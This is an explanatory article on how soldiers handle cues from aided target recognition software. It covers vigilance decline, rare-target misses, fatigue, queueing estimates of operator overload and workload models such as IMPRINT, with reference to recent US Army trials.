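# Soldiers and automated target cues: attention, workload and the design of aided target recognition

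## What aided target recognition does and what it leaves to the soldier

Aided target recognition (AiTR) is software that searches the output of a camera, radar or other sensor for possible targets and points them out to a person, who decides what each one is and what to do about it. Armies want it mainly for speed, since a crew that finds the enemy sooner is more likely to win the fight and survive. During the Cold War, planners imagined columns of Soviet armour advancing through the Fulda Gap in West Germany. Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, contrasts that scenario with the newer and harder problem of picking out the person in a city street who intends to kill.

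Automatic target recognition uses much the same processing but acts without a person. The usual example is a missile seeker that finds its own target in the last part of its flight. Aided target recognition only puts a mark on an image. Ratches, a former chief scientist of the US Army's night-vision laboratory, expected the aided kind to mature sooner because a human takes over the harder judgements. But someone has to look at every mark, and the people who do this have other work.

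### One cue, from sensor to decision

For example, an armoured vehicle might carry a commander, a gunner and a driver. It has a remote weapon station, a roof-mounted gun that the gunner aims and fires from inside using a screen. The station's thermal camera sweeps a valley and shows a warm shape near a tree line 1,800 metres away.

The software first removes noise from the image. It then extracts features, cuts out regions that differ from their background and compares them with its data on known targets. In the older systems that Ratches describes, these data were templates or stored models of vehicles; engineers now train models on large sets of example images. The comparison yields a score from 0 to 1, say 0.81. Before the mission, somebody set a threshold of 0.70, the strength of evidence at which the aid issues a cue. A lower threshold would catch more targets but also mark more rocks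 and tractors. The score is above the threshold, so a box appears around the shape on the gunner's screen. The box is the cue, and the gunner is the operator, the person who receives it. A cue could also be an arrow, a vibration or a tone.

The crew does the rest. The gunner, who has been watching the road, glances at the box, zooms in, switches to the daylight camera and makes out a turret and a long barrel. The commander compares the position with the map of friendly units, judges the vehicle hostile and decides whether to fire, report it, keep watching or leave it alone. If the score had been 0.65, no box would have appeared, and the gunner would have had to find the tank without a cue.

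The amount of information the software provides with a box varies a good deal. Detecting a target means establishing that something of military interest is there. Ratches distinguishes this from classifying it (tracked or wheeled), recognising it (tank or truck) and identifying it (an American M1 tank or a Soviet-designed T-72), and reports that algorithms did markedly worse at recognition and identification than at detection. This is a problem for the crew because the commander most needs to know whose tank it is before firing, and a correct "tank" label does not provide that. The gap is wider still with people, since an aid may correctly mark a man with a shovel without indicating whether he is burying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

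### Scoring the aid

Each time the aid inspects an object, it marks a target (a hit), fails to mark a target (a miss), marks a non-target (a false alarm) or leaves a non-target unmarked (a correct rejection). Suppose that in an hour the crew's aid inspects 1,000 objects, of which 20 are hostile vehicles. These numbers are invented, but targets are commonly a small share of the objects inspected.

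| | Aid draws a box | Aid draws no box |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hostile vehicles | 18 hits | 2 misses |
| 980 other objects | 49 false alarms | 931 correct rejections |

The base rate, the share of inspected objects that are targets, is 2 per cent. The aid's reliability, the share of its judgements that are correct, is 949 in 1,000, or about 95 per cent. Its precision, the share of cues that point to real targets, is 18 in 67, or about 27 per cent. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise the aid as right 95 per cent of the time, even though nearly three in four of the boxes the gunner sees surround something harmless. This happens because the base rate is low, which gives the aid 49 times as many chances for a false alarm as for a hit in the valley.

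Correct rejections are hard to count in real terrain because it isn't divided into a set number of objects. Ratches explains that testers of ground systems therefore usually report false alarms per square degree of the scene. A reliability figure is hard to interpret without knowing how testers counted the times the aid gave no cue.

### The state of the crew

The same box can help one crew and burden another, depending on what else they are doing. Workload is the demand of the tasks relative to what the operator can give. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Our gunner would rate six things:

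- mental demand: how much searching, remembering and deciding the task took
- physical demand: how much bodily exertion it took
- temporal demand: how rushed the pace felt
- performance: how well or badly the gunner thinks it went
- effort: how hard the gunner had to work to reach that standard
- frustration: how irritated or discouraged the gunner felt

An overall score combines the six ratings, sometimes giving more weight to the scales that matter most in the task. The separate ratings are worth keeping because opposite changes can cancel out in the average. For example, an aid that spares the gunner a long search but produces dozens of false alarms could lower mental demand and raise frustration.

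Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. For example, a commander has situation awareness if he or she knows that a tank is by the tree line, that its gun covers the bridge and that the lead vehicle will drive into the tank's view within a minute. A box around the tank provides the first of these facts and perhaps part of the second.

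Two further terms describe mistakes a crew can make even with a good aid. Complacency is checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants. For example, a gunner stops scanning the left flank after the aid has correctly marked no targets there for an hour. Automation bias is adopting the aid's answer instead of examining the evidence oneself. For example, the aid labels a farm tractor "tank", and the commander accepts the label although a careful look at the screen would have shown a tractor.

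### Three ways to be the bottleneck

Ratches wrote that in 2011 people were still much better than algorithms at telling targets from clutter, but could not work through the available imagery fast enough to engage targets effectively. That limit is the basis for the common claim that the soldier is the bottleneck, which is too coarse to act on. A crew can be slow to notice the cue, slow to check it, or slow to decide because other tasks are waiting, and fixing one of these delays may do nothing for the others.

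Gunners fail to notice the box when it appears at the edge of the screen while they are watching the road, or when it slides out of view as the turret turns. The cause is where their attention was and how well the box drew it. It may help to make the box more conspicuous, place it better, or use a signal to another sense, such as a vibration on the side where the target is.

None of that shortens the check. If the gunner in the example needs 15 seconds for each box, checking the hour's 67 boxes takes almost 17 minutes, over 12 of them spent on things that are not targets. Ratches reports that false alarms in ground combat could be frequent enough for operators to switch the aid off. The remedies are fewer false alarms and a better picture. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, an infantryman who flew the Bolt-M, an armed drone, at an Army exercise in July 2026 wishes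 for better optics to assess targets. Army engineers are working on the same problem with a light folded telescope for drones, which the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research enables Soldiers to 'see' farther through advanced UAS optics* describes as something to be used with target-recognition software.

Soldiers sometimes have very little time to check a cue. In May 2026 the Pentagon asked industry for an aid to help vehicle crews shoot down small drones with remote weapon stations. According to Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026), the aid must detect drones beyond 600 metres, the weapon must engage them at 100 metres or more, and the system must cope with speeds of at least 30 metres per second. A drone flying straight at the vehicle at that speed covers the 500 metres between those two distances in about 17 seconds. The solicitation also requires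 a human in the loop, so the soldier has to look at the cue, check it and decide whether to fire within that time.

The last limit can apply even when the crew sees the box at once and agrees that it surrounds a tank. The commander may be on the radio while the driver asks which track to take and a second cue arrives. Maj. Gen. Cain Baker, who commands the Army's aviation centre, complained in October 2026 of a similar problem in helicopters, where pilots now face several tablets, several data feeds and a growing number of radios. Defense Daily's *U.S. Army Aviation Center of Excellence Wants Recon Drones With Multiple Sensors* reports that he wants to take work out of the cockpit by having drones share what they sense with one another and manoeuvre around a threat without calling the pilot about every sighting. A crew could also hand the checking to someone else, or agree beforehand which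 tasks can wait. A faster algorithm would make matters worse by adding to the cues the commander has yet to deal with.

A designer can tell these cases apart by logging when the cue appears, when the gunner first looks at it, when the crew decides what the object is and when somebody acts. The total time alone is not enough to distinguish them. Ratches cites tests in which people with an aid acquired targets about ten times as fast as people without one, but that figure doesn't show which part of the work became shorter.

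### Where the aids stand in 2025 and 2026

Much of the current American work concerns small drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) starts with a soldier who manually monitors a drone's video for long periods and over large areas. The C5ISR Center, the Army's research centre for sensors, communications and command systems, has built an alternative with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The drone takes off, flies to an area, searches it and sends its detections to a device that squads already carry. Soldiers tried this at Project Convergence Capstone 5, a large Army experiment in the Californian desert. One squad leader called it a game changer and liked being able to choose which detected targets to nominate for attack. The Army had not yet fielded the software then. In autumn 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveGov reported that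 the centre had since tested it with an operational unit and adapted it in response to the soldiers' comments. A live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona was to follow, and the centre was pairing the software with a program that coordinates groups of drones. If each soldier has more drones as a result, each will presumably also receive more cues.

The other main effort is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to bring together data from sensors, staffs and guns. Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025) reported that target recognition entered its trials in November 2025, at an exercise called Ivy Sting 2. The 4th Infantry Division spent a week training models to recognise old vehicle hulks on a firing range. The software then picked one out in a drone's video, and a fire mission followed. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said the trial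 used a single target whose position the soldiers more or less knew, and that telling several targets apart was still to come (U.S. Army, *Next Generation Command and Control*, 2025, a transcript of the press call). Ellis also confirmed that a person looked at the target before any decision to fire. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, likewise describes models that nominate targets and a commander who reviews them and decides.

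Bailey and Walker (2026) report in *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* that by May 2026 commanders had expanded their use of target recognition at a full division exercise. Two months later, however, the soldiers whom DefenseScoop interviewed at Project Convergence Capstone 6 identified targets themselves from the video. None of them said that their drones were on the NGC2 network, although the maker of one drone said that it was. The Army nevertheless declared the prototyping over, and Ellis called the system "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The system has spread unevenly. In September, Lawrence (2026) reported in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* that the corps had received only the communications and computing layers and would get the data and application layers later. In October, Ceder (2026) reported in *US Army taps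 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* that the software was being delivered to I Corps.

The Army's statements about workload are confident but offer little evidence. Lafontaine lists less fatigue among the aims of the drone project, and Bailey and Walker list lower cognitive load among the goals of the May exercise, but neither source gives a measurement. In the Ivy Sting transcript, Ellis presents the aid as relief for people who monitor many feeds and get tired, but has no figure even for the time it saved. Some of the relief that officials describe has little to do with cues. An artillery commander on the same call was referring to soldiers no longer having to set up and troubleshoot old equipment.

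On that call, Joseph Welch, the civilian official who led NGC2, argued that false targets do little harm because soldiers know where to look and can quickly reject them. That may be true when there are only a few cues on open ground, but it is hard to reconcile with Ratches's account of operators who switched the aid off, and a trial against one known target cannot show whether Welch is right. To test his claim, the Army would have to publish how many false cues soldiers received per hour, how long they took to reject each one and what they missed meanwhile, preferably with workload ratings from the same soldiers with and without the aid. Capstone 6 could have supplied some of these data, but the measure that one officer there described in *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026) was how quickly data moves and how much that helps commanders. The Army's test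 command collected soldiers' comments and matched them with system logs, but told DefenseScoop that it had no results on NGC2 to share yet.

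## Why people watching sensor feeds miss targets

Ratches's judgement that people beat algorithms at telling targets from clutter probably holds best for someone who is alert, expects a target and is looking in the right place. People who watch sensor feeds for hours often meet none of these conditions. Their detection falls as the watch goes on, they miss targets because targets are rare, they fail to see things they were not looking for, and they get tired. All four problems look the same to a supervisor, because a target was on the screen and nobody reported it, but they need different remedies, and a cue helps much more with some than with others.

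### Detection that falls during a watch

During the Second World War, British radar observers hunting submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked U-boats, although they seemed highly motivated. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, recounts how the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find the cause. He had people watch a pointer that moved 0.3 inches along the edge of a blank clock face every second and occasionally jumped 0.6 inches. For two hours, they had to press a key whenever they saw a double jump. The double jumps were clear enough to anyone who was ready for them, but detections fell sharply between the first and second half-hours and kept falling slowly after that.

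Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. According to See, at least half of the final loss typically occurs within 15 minutes, and the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35. Mackworth also looked for remedies, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), Klein and Feltmate's history of the research. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline in people keeping watch, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. A supervisor can therefore recognise the decrement by inserting test targets into the feed and checking whether detection drops within the first half-hour and recovers after an interruption.

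It is less clear how often this happens on real displays. A 1977 report by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, cites a critic named Elliott, who objected that close simulations of radar and sonar searches never produced the steep early drop and usually produced no drop at all. The following year, FAA researchers had 52 people watch a simulated air-traffic display for two hours and found that they took longer to notice changes as the session went on. See describes a later experiment at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, in which researchers added fake aircraft tracks to the live air picture. Time on watch made no overall difference, but operators on the midnight shift did get worse. See counts this as agreeing with the laboratory work, but it fits at least as well with the idea that a long watch mainly impairs people who are already working against their body clock.

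The study most similar to watching a drone feed used closed-circuit television. According to See, 42 working operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants for four kinds of behaviour, such as someone picking up a small object. About 23 per cent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. Their attention came and went rather than declining steadily.

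### Exhausted, bored or harder to convince

Researchers still disagree about what declines during a watch. Resource theory, which See considers the best supported account, treats attention as a limited supply that a demanding watch uses up faster than the brain restores it. An older view held that watches are too easy and people become under-aroused. Grier (2003) counters that people who have just done a vigilance task report a high workload on the NASA-TLX. This is evidence against the idea that watching is restful, but it doesn't rule out boredom as the cause, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull is also hard work.

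A second explanation is that the operator's attention lapses. Someone who daydreams or looks away for ten seconds detects nothing in that time, however good their eyesight and judgement. Klein and Feltmate cite a reanalysis of a large data set with a method that allowed for such lapses. In that reanalysis, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of ability.

The remaining explanation is that operators raise their criterion, the strength of evidence they need before they report a target. The criterion is the human counterpart of the aid's threshold. Operators may start a watch expecting more targets than there are, then become less willing to report them as few appear. On this account, they miss more targets even though they see as well as they did at the start.

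Detection data can help to separate these explanations, provided somebody counts the false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain the logic with signal detection theory. Every object gives the observer some amount of evidence, and targets give more on average, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the averages. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

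*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and the criterion *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

A higher *c* means a more cautious observer. The numbers below are invented. Hits fall from 80 to 70 in each of the three later cases.

| | Hits (of 100 targets) | False alarms (of 400 non-targets) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-hour | 80 | 40 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Later, with lost sensitivity | 70 | 68 | 1.48 | 0.21 |
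| Later, with a stricter criterion | 70 | 22 | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Later, not looking one-eighth of the time | 70 | 35 | 1.88 | 0.42 |

False alarms rise when an operator loses sensitivity and fall when an operator becomes more cautious. The inattentive operator in the last row is as able and willing to report as before, but the formulas count the lapses as a mixture of lost sensitivity and extra caution. Klein and Feltmate warn of this confusion.

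Missed targets are also hard to interpret when false alarms are very rare, as they are in many vigilance experiments. An operator who raised no false alarms in the first half-hour cannot raise fewer in the second, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hits. Skinner and Giesbrecht note that this result is indistinguishable from lost sensitivity.

Published studies disagree about how widely sensitivity falls. Studies in the 1970s usually found that people adopted a stricter criterion, and that sensitivity fell mainly when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell much more widely. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment by Thomson and colleagues, who asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group the stream included near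 misses, the names of other creatures, which drew more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when the researchers pooled all the words, but not when they compared the targets with the near misses alone, and people grew more cautious by either measure. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, though they accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts. They expect that no single explanation will be enough, since several causes can operate at once.

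A unit that wants to diagnose its own operators needs to put decoys into the feed as well as test targets, including some decoys that resemble targets. Without decoys, it will learn how many targets people miss but have little idea why.

### Targets missed because they are rare

Operators can also miss targets in the first minutes of a shift. In most vigilance experiments the signal vanishes quickly, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people who screen X-rays look at an image for as long as they choose. They still miss things when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this with an artificial baggage-screening task in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, misses rose from 7 to 30 per cent when the share of images containing a target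 fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, list three reasons people miss rare targets: they stop searching too soon, they demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they press the "no target" key out of habit. Eye-tracking supports the first reason. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer.

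The evidence for a stricter criterion is strong. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. The searchers could apparently still tell a target from a non-target, but they had come to expect that there was nothing to find.

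The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that an image was empty, which strengthens the expectation that the next one will be too. Sensor operators seldom get such immediate feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for many real jobs. But the problem persists in practice, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed rare targets.

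The tendency to miss rare targets is also hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including pairs of searchers and enforced slower responses. Only one worked: short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, between long stretches of rare targets without it. It also increased false alarms. A supervisor might suspect this problem when operators spend less and less time on empty images, or when they miss isolated test targets but find similar ones that appear in a cluster.

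### Looking straight at something unexpected

People can also miss a large, obvious object because they are focused on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and in the last scan they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, though eye-tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

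The radiologists were searching for small, bright, round spots, and a dark gorilla matched none of those features. Searching well for one thing partly means ignoring everything else, so expertise doesn't prevent such misses. An analyst counting trucks in drone video could similarly look at a man with a rocket launcher on a roof and not notice him. Danger may make this worse. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997) describes how people under stress take in fewer of the available signals. Stress narrows their attention rather than their eyesight, since a conspicuous signal can still draw their attention to the edge of the visual field.

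When operators miss a different kind of object because they are concentrating on the assigned target, they still do well on that target, and they see the missed object at once when shown the recording afterwards. More rest or more practice on the same target would not obviously help, but giving a second person a different question to answer about the same video might.

### Fatigue and the undersea experiment

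Fatigue depends more on hours awake and the time of day than on minutes at the screen. It can also cause less visible harm while leaving detection intact. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reported this in people trained to search sonar images of the sea floor for threats.

Forty-one active-duty service members stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine, nicotine or naps. The researchers analysed only 36 of them because they could not confirm that the other five had stayed awake throughout. Each person searched sonar images for targets at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day, in sessions of up to three hours. The images were real sonar data with ten artificial targets added, five of which were the type the operator had been told to find. Operators drew a box around each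 suspected target, named its type and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

In three of the four sessions, a simulated aid drew dashed circles around possible targets of the main type, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The aid missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates that are secret but similar to those of systems in service. Half the participants worked without the aid at 7 a.m. on the first day and the other half at 6 p.m., so everybody had one unaided session while rested. By the last session, their average sleepiness had risen from 4 to 8 on a nine-point scale. It hardly changed within a session, which suggests that the hours awake caused the rise, rather than the task.

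| Smith and colleagues: averages | Rested, no aid | Rested, with aid | Midnight, with aid | Next morning, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| False-alarm rate | 80% | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| Minutes taken | 89 | 103 | 84 | 73 |
| Match between confidence and accuracy (0.5 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | not applicable | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

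The false-alarm rates look worse than they are because few things counted as correct rejections. These were mainly targets of the other types that the operator labelled correctly and wrong circles that the operator rejected. Ordinary seabed that the operator sensibly ignored did not count.

The aid did not help rested operators find more targets and may have slowed them down, though the evidence for that is weak. Detection held up through the night, but nobody worked without the aid while tired, so the experiment could not establish whether the aid helped. In an earlier experiment by the same group, operators without an aid also kept up their performance when short of sleep. Smith and colleagues therefore credit training and practice.

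Operators became worse at knowing when they were wrong. The 0.75 in the table means that, if you compared one correct and one incorrect call by the same operator, the operator would have been more confident in the correct one about three times in four. By the next morning that had fallen to seven in ten. Confidence in correct calls stayed about the same, while average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5. The change is modest and has moderate statistical support, but it matters because the navy uses the confidence ratings to decide what to send to check or neutralise an object. Smith and colleagues suggest that lack of sleep harms self-monitoring, which relies on the front of the brain, sooner than it harms simple detection.

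Trust in the aid also fell, although the aid behaved the same way throughout. People still responded to its circles as before, accepting roughly a quarter of the wrong ones and rejecting about a fifth of the correct ones in every session. The tired sessions always came last, so repeated use of the aid may explain part of the loss of trust.

A supervisor who tracked only hits would have noticed nothing wrong with these operators, who even finished faster. The warning sign is that they become more confident in their mistakes, which can be detected only by comparing their confidence ratings with the correct answers on test images.

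### Which failures a cue can repair

A cue should help most with rare targets, because it changes how rare they are among the objects a person checks. In the armoured vehicle example, only one object in 50 was hostile, but more than one box in four marked a hostile vehicle. A gunner checking the boxes therefore has good reason to expect a target and keep looking. Two hostile vehicles remain among the 933 unmarked objects, about one in 470, so a gunner searching outside the boxes has even less reason to expect a target than without the cue.

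A cue needs to show where to look. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 45 novices an aid that was right about 85 per cent of the time but indicated only whether a bag contained a weapon. People did worse with it overall. The researchers attribute this to the aid's moderate reliability, but an aid of this kind also leaves the entire search to the person. Half the bags contained a weapon, so the study did not test rare targets.

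Automated cues only partly address the vigilance decrement, because the gunner must still watch for the cues. A box that appears suddenly can bring back a gunner's wandering attention, and the gunner no longer has to find every faint shape unaided. But the gunner has to stay ready for boxes, most of which turn out to be false. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a similar job in network security, where analysts investigate alerts one by one, most of them false, and the work is monotonous and needs sustained attention. An alarm also doesn't guarantee a response. See lists a 2012 break-in at a uranium store in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where three protesters set off alarms in a system that guards were monitoring but went undetected for more than two hours.

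Cues do little to help operators find unexpected objects, since an aid marks only what its makers trained it to mark. They may make operators more likely to miss such objects if they hold the operator's attention (attentional tunnelling) or if the operator assumes that the aid has found everything. Smith and colleagues add that people tend to stop searching once they have found one target, and a correct cue leads them to that first target sooner.

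A cue doesn't make an operator less tired. It can spare a tired operator some searching, but the operator also has to judge every circle. The undersea operators grew more confident in their false alarms as the night went on. At seven in the morning, the person checking the aid may still find the targets, but their confidence may be a worse guide to which reports need a second look.

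## Estimating whether one operator can keep up

Even a rested, alert operator who is good at telling tanks from tractors can fall behind if cues arrive faster than one person can check them. A designer can estimate whether this will happen before building anything, using a few counts and some arithmetic. The estimate is rough, but it can rule out a design that seemed reasonable.

### From cues per hour to delay

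The estimate starts with a list of everything the operator has to do in the busiest hour of the mission, including watching the feeds and handling radio calls, chat messages, reports and map updates. The designer notes how often each task comes up and how many seconds it takes. The number of cues, including false ones, depends partly on the aid's threshold. The time for checking a cue should run until the operator has found their place on the screen again and is ready for the next cue.

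Workload estimates can easily leave out messages. On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, and killed as many as 23 civilians. A Predator drone crew in Nevada had followed the vehicles on video for hours. Maj. Gen. Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting and thought the crew too inclined towards a strike. Military officials later also cited information overload. While watching the video, the crew was handling dozens of radio and chat exchanges with analysts and troops, and it gave too little attention to mentions of children in the convoy. Overload was therefore one cause among several, but an estimate based on the video alone would have missed it.

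Utilisation is the share of an operator's time taken up by incoming work. It equals the number of cues multiplied by the time each one takes, divided by the time available. If an operator watches six feeds that each produce 10 cues an hour, and each check takes 40 seconds, the checks take up 2,400 seconds of a 3,600-second hour, or 67 per cent.

The operator seems to have a third of the hour to spare. But cues don't arrive at even intervals, and one that appears during a check has to wait. Let *λ* be the number of cues per second, *s* the average seconds per check and *T* the average time from a cue's appearance to the end of its check. In a simple random-arrival queue, a new cue finds *λT* cues ahead of it on average, including the one the operator is checking. Each of those takes *s* seconds, and then the new cue takes *s* seconds too:

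*T* = *s*(*λT* + 1), which gives *T* = *s* / (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* = *λs* is the utilisation.

In the example, *T* is 40 divided by one-third, or 120 seconds. The table shows what happens if the same six feeds get busier.

| Cues per feed per hour | Utilisation | Average time to clear a cue | Cues waiting or under check | Cues taking over five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 60 seconds | 0.5 | under 1% |
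| 10 | 67% | 120 seconds | 2 | 8% |
| 12 | 80% | 200 seconds | 4 | 22% |
| 13.5 | 90% | 400 seconds | 9 | 47% |
| 15 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |

Raising the number of cues by about a third, from 10 to 13.5 per feed, more than triples the average delay. Near the top of the range, small errors in the estimate and small improvements therefore both matter a great deal. At 13.5 cues per feed, a better picture that cut the check from 40 to 30 seconds would reduce the average delay from 400 seconds to about 92. But other duties add to the delay. If the operator with 10 cues per feed also had to answer 18 radio calls an hour, at 40 seconds each, utilisation would rise to 87 per cent and the average delay to 300 seconds.

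A designer who knows how long a cue can wait can calculate an acceptable utilisation instead of guessing. Rearranging the formula gives a limit of 1 − *s*/*T*. With 40-second checks, the limit is 67 per cent for a unit that can tolerate an average of two minutes and 33 per cent for one that needs an average of one minute.

A delay can be fatal even when the gunner's average workload is low. The gunner with 67 boxes an hour and 15 seconds per check has a utilisation of only 28 per cent, but the average delay is about 21 seconds and the attack drone described earlier leaves the gunner about 17 seconds. A cue for such a drone therefore has to interrupt whatever the gunner is doing.

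### Where people differ from the queue

Engineers use similar calculations to schedule factory work. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) describes a proposal by Moray and colleagues to apply this scheduling theory to mental work, treating the person as a machine with jobs to do. The formula above holds only if cues arrive independently at a steady average rate, and if most checks are short while a few are very long. The operator must also take cues in order, never abandon one, and work at the same speed however many are waiting.

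Battlefield cues come in bursts. When a tank company crosses a ridge, several vehicles appear at once, and if three feeds cover the ridge, the operator may get three cues for each vehicle. These bursts make delays longer than the formula predicts, while checks that vary little in length make them shorter. If every check took exactly 40 seconds, the average time to clear a cue would be 80 seconds at 67 per cent utilisation and 220 seconds at 90 per cent.

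People also change how they work when they are busy. In *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling*, Mitchell and Samms say an overloaded person might stop the current task, ignore a new one, or do tasks one after another that should be done together. Only the last resembles a queue. An operator who ignores cues can have a short average delay because the log has no finishing times for unchecked cues. A trial should therefore count abandoned cues as well as slow ones. It should also compare accuracy in busy and quiet periods, since an operator can shorten the queue by checking each cue less carefully.

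Mitchell notes that performance can suffer when workload is too low as well as too high, so the lowest utilisation is not always the best. An operator who gets one cue an hour has a long, dull watch like the one in Mackworth's clock test.

### Why a second screen costs more than a radio

The sum above treats a second of listening like a second of looking, which is wrong when tasks overlap. A gunner can listen to a short radio message while scanning a tree line, but can't easily read the same message as text while scanning, even if reading and listening take the same time.

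Older theories held that all mental work draws on one limited pool of resources. Joyner (2006), in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload*, lists findings these theories struggled to explain: some pairs of tasks interfere much more than others, making one task harder sometimes does no harm to the other, and people can do certain pairs together perfectly well. Multiple-resource theory instead proposes several partly separate pools. Two tasks interfere more when they draw on the same pool, and the interference grows when either task is hard.

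The version developed by the psychologist Christopher Wickens separates the pools along four dimensions:

- perceiving and thinking, as against choosing and carrying out a response: steering disrupts another steering task more than it disrupts mental arithmetic
- seeing as against hearing, with a further division in vision between fine detail and the general sense of position and movement
- spatial as against verbal work: judging a direction goes better with remembering a call sign than with judging another direction
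- responding by hand as against by voice: a person tracking a target can call out digits more easily than type them

Wickens's *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* presents the multiple resource model as a way to predict overload when people do several things at once, and applies a computational version to simulated driving. The most useful prediction for a designer is that two visual tasks usually interfere with each other more than a visual and an auditory task do. The eyes can examine only one small area closely at a time, and both visual tasks then need the same kind of processing. This is why designers use vibrating belts and spoken cues.

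However, a message sent by sound still takes mental effort. In *Friend/foe Identification Accuracy And Shooting Performance*, Burke (2007) gave people a memory task through sound while they shot at enemy targets and held fire on friendly ones in a simulator. Their workload rose with the demands on them, and their shooting got worse. The tasks used different senses, but remembering and deciding whom to shoot both took thought. A tone that means "look left" should interfere much less than a spoken description that the gunner has to remember and interpret.

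Adding feeds can also slow each check. Joyner cites a 1994 experiment by Murray in which people took longer to find targets as the number of displays increased. She describes the rise as linear, with a slope of 1.94, but also says that response time almost doubled between one display and two, and again between two and three. These descriptions conflict, because if a linear rise doubles the time from one display to two, it adds only half again from two to three. Murray's result is good evidence that adding displays slows people down, but these figures are a poor basis for predicting by how much.

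A small increase in the time each check takes can overload a busy operator. If the operator with six feeds and 40-second checks were given two more feeds, and checks still took 40 seconds, utilisation would rise to 89 per cent and the average delay to six minutes. If the additional screens also lengthened each check by five seconds, utilisation would reach 100 per cent and the operator would never catch up.

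### Predicting overload with IMPRINT

The US Army's Improved Performance Research Integration Tool (IMPRINT) is a simulation that combines timing with multiple-resource theory. Analysts can use it while a vehicle is still only a concept. As Mitchell explains, the analyst breaks a mission into tasks and enters who does each one, in what order and how long it takes. The software runs the mission repeatedly, drawing the task times at random from a range because people's times vary.

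The analyst also rates how heavily each task uses each resource on a scale from 0 to 7. On the original visual scale, noticing that an image has appeared scores 1.0, inspecting something 4.0, reading a symbol 5.9 and searching continuously 7.0. Similar scales cover hearing, thinking and movement. When tasks overlap, the simpler form of IMPRINT adds up the ratings for each resource, so doing two visual tasks rated 4.1 and 3.2 at once gives a visual workload of 7.3. The analyst can see which tasks cause peaks in workload, but in this form a high workload doesn't make the simulated soldier perform worse.

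The more advanced form adds penalties for conflict. The analyst gives each pair of resources and pieces of equipment a conflict value from 0, for none, to 1, for total conflict. With two tasks that each use one resource, the penalty is the conflict value multiplied by the sum of the ratings. The revised scale used in this form gives visual searching a 6.0, and it gives 3.0 both to inspecting something and to understanding one or two spoken words. The conflict values in this example are invented:

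| While searching for targets, the gunner also | Sum of ratings | Conflict value | Penalty | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inspects a picture on a second screen | 9.0 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 16.2 |
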